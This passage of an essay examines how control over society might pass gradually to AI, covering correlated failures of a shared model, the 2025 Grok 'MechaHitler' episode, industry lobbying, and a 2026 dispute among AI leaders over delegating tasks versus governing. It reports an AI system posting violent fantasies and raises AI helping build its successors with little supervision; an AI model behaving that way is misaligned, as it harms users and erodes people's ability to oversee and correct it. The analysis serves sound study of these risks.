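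Like the safety gains that Pinker cites, these reforms depended on regular accidents that were visible and survivable. AI might provide them if firms' systems failed independently. If a thousand firms each made 1,000 decisions a day, and one decision in 10 million caused a disaster, there would be one about every ten days, and regulators would soon notice. But if the firms all used the same model, and it failed only in some rare situation such as a war or a financial panic, there might be years without a disaster and then hundreds in a day. Christiano feared something similar, and added that people who were good at fixing small failures might get no medium-sized warnings.

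A visible failure also does not guarantee a response. In July 2025 Grok, the AI built into the social network X, began calling itself "MechaHitler" and posting violent fantasies after an update. According to the AI Futures Project, the company took it down briefly, and millions of people went on asking it factual questions once it returned. The case suggests that embarrassment alone changes little, but the posts killed no one, so it is a poor guide to how governments would respond to deaths.

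Regulators must also remain independent of the firms they regulate. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that profit from replacing people to spend some of those profits on influencing politics and public opinion, which would make it easier to replace more people. Steamboat and mining companies also lobbied and eventually lost, but they lost to a public made up of workers whom the economy needed and governments had to please.

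### Performing tasks and governing

In late November 2026, leaders of the AI industry quarreled publicly over whether people should hand decisions to superintelligent AI. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency to AI*, reported that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would safely hand over authority to such systems, and in many cases should. Supporters of that view argue, for example, that people ought to drive much less if statistics show that self-driving cars are safer than human drivers. Mills also cited a February interview in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that in safety-critical cases "we really want to turn it over" to AI. Amodei had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

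Executives at rival companies objected. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" at a conference that month, according to Castro.

Amodei replied on the day the Axios report appeared that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. According to *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026), Amodei opposes letting AI govern but has mixed views about letting it complete particular tasks, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He thinks this is clearly desirable in many cases because it would save lives. He accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control without building their products any differently. Axios stood by its report.

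If Amodei's distinction holds, the argument that control passes to machines gradually fails at its last step, because people could delegate any number of tasks and still be in charge overall. The distinction is convincing for driving, since a passenger who takes a self-driving car to work still chooses where to work, and the state can still ban the car.

The distinction is much less clear inside a government, since governing consists largely of tasks. A ministry might have AI systems forecast the effects of each policy, draft the regulations, decide individual cases and answer the minister's questions about how the work is going. The minister signs everything and can refuse, but knows only what the systems report and has no staff who could produce an alternative. Each job is a task on Amodei's list or close to one. For the distinction to protect people, someone would have to decide which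 combinations of tasks amount to governing, and leave those with people even when AI does them better. Amodei says that society should never trade self-determination for efficiency, but none of the leaders in the dispute proposed a rule for deciding which combinations those are.

No one in the quarrel publicly defended a handover of society, yet all three companies sell or develop the systems that would make one possible. The gradual argument predicts this, but it would also be true if the leaders meant what they said and succeeded. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, thinks many people in the industry privately expect a handover. He calls this a "silent consensus" in *The Silent Consensus* (2026), an essay based on a lecture at Harvard. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports his view that people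 share this expectation because they think a handover is inevitable, not because they think it is good. Their belief could help bring a handover about, since a company that considers it inevitable has little reason to put itself at a disadvantage by resisting alone.

Amodei sees reasons to slow or stop some automation of tasks, including severe job disruption and AI that helps build its successors without adequate human supervision. AI could then improve faster than people can control it or adapt. His company, Anthropic, will be an early test of whether people can keep supervising that work. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) reports Anthropic's statement that Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the company's code in September and speeds up development of the next model.
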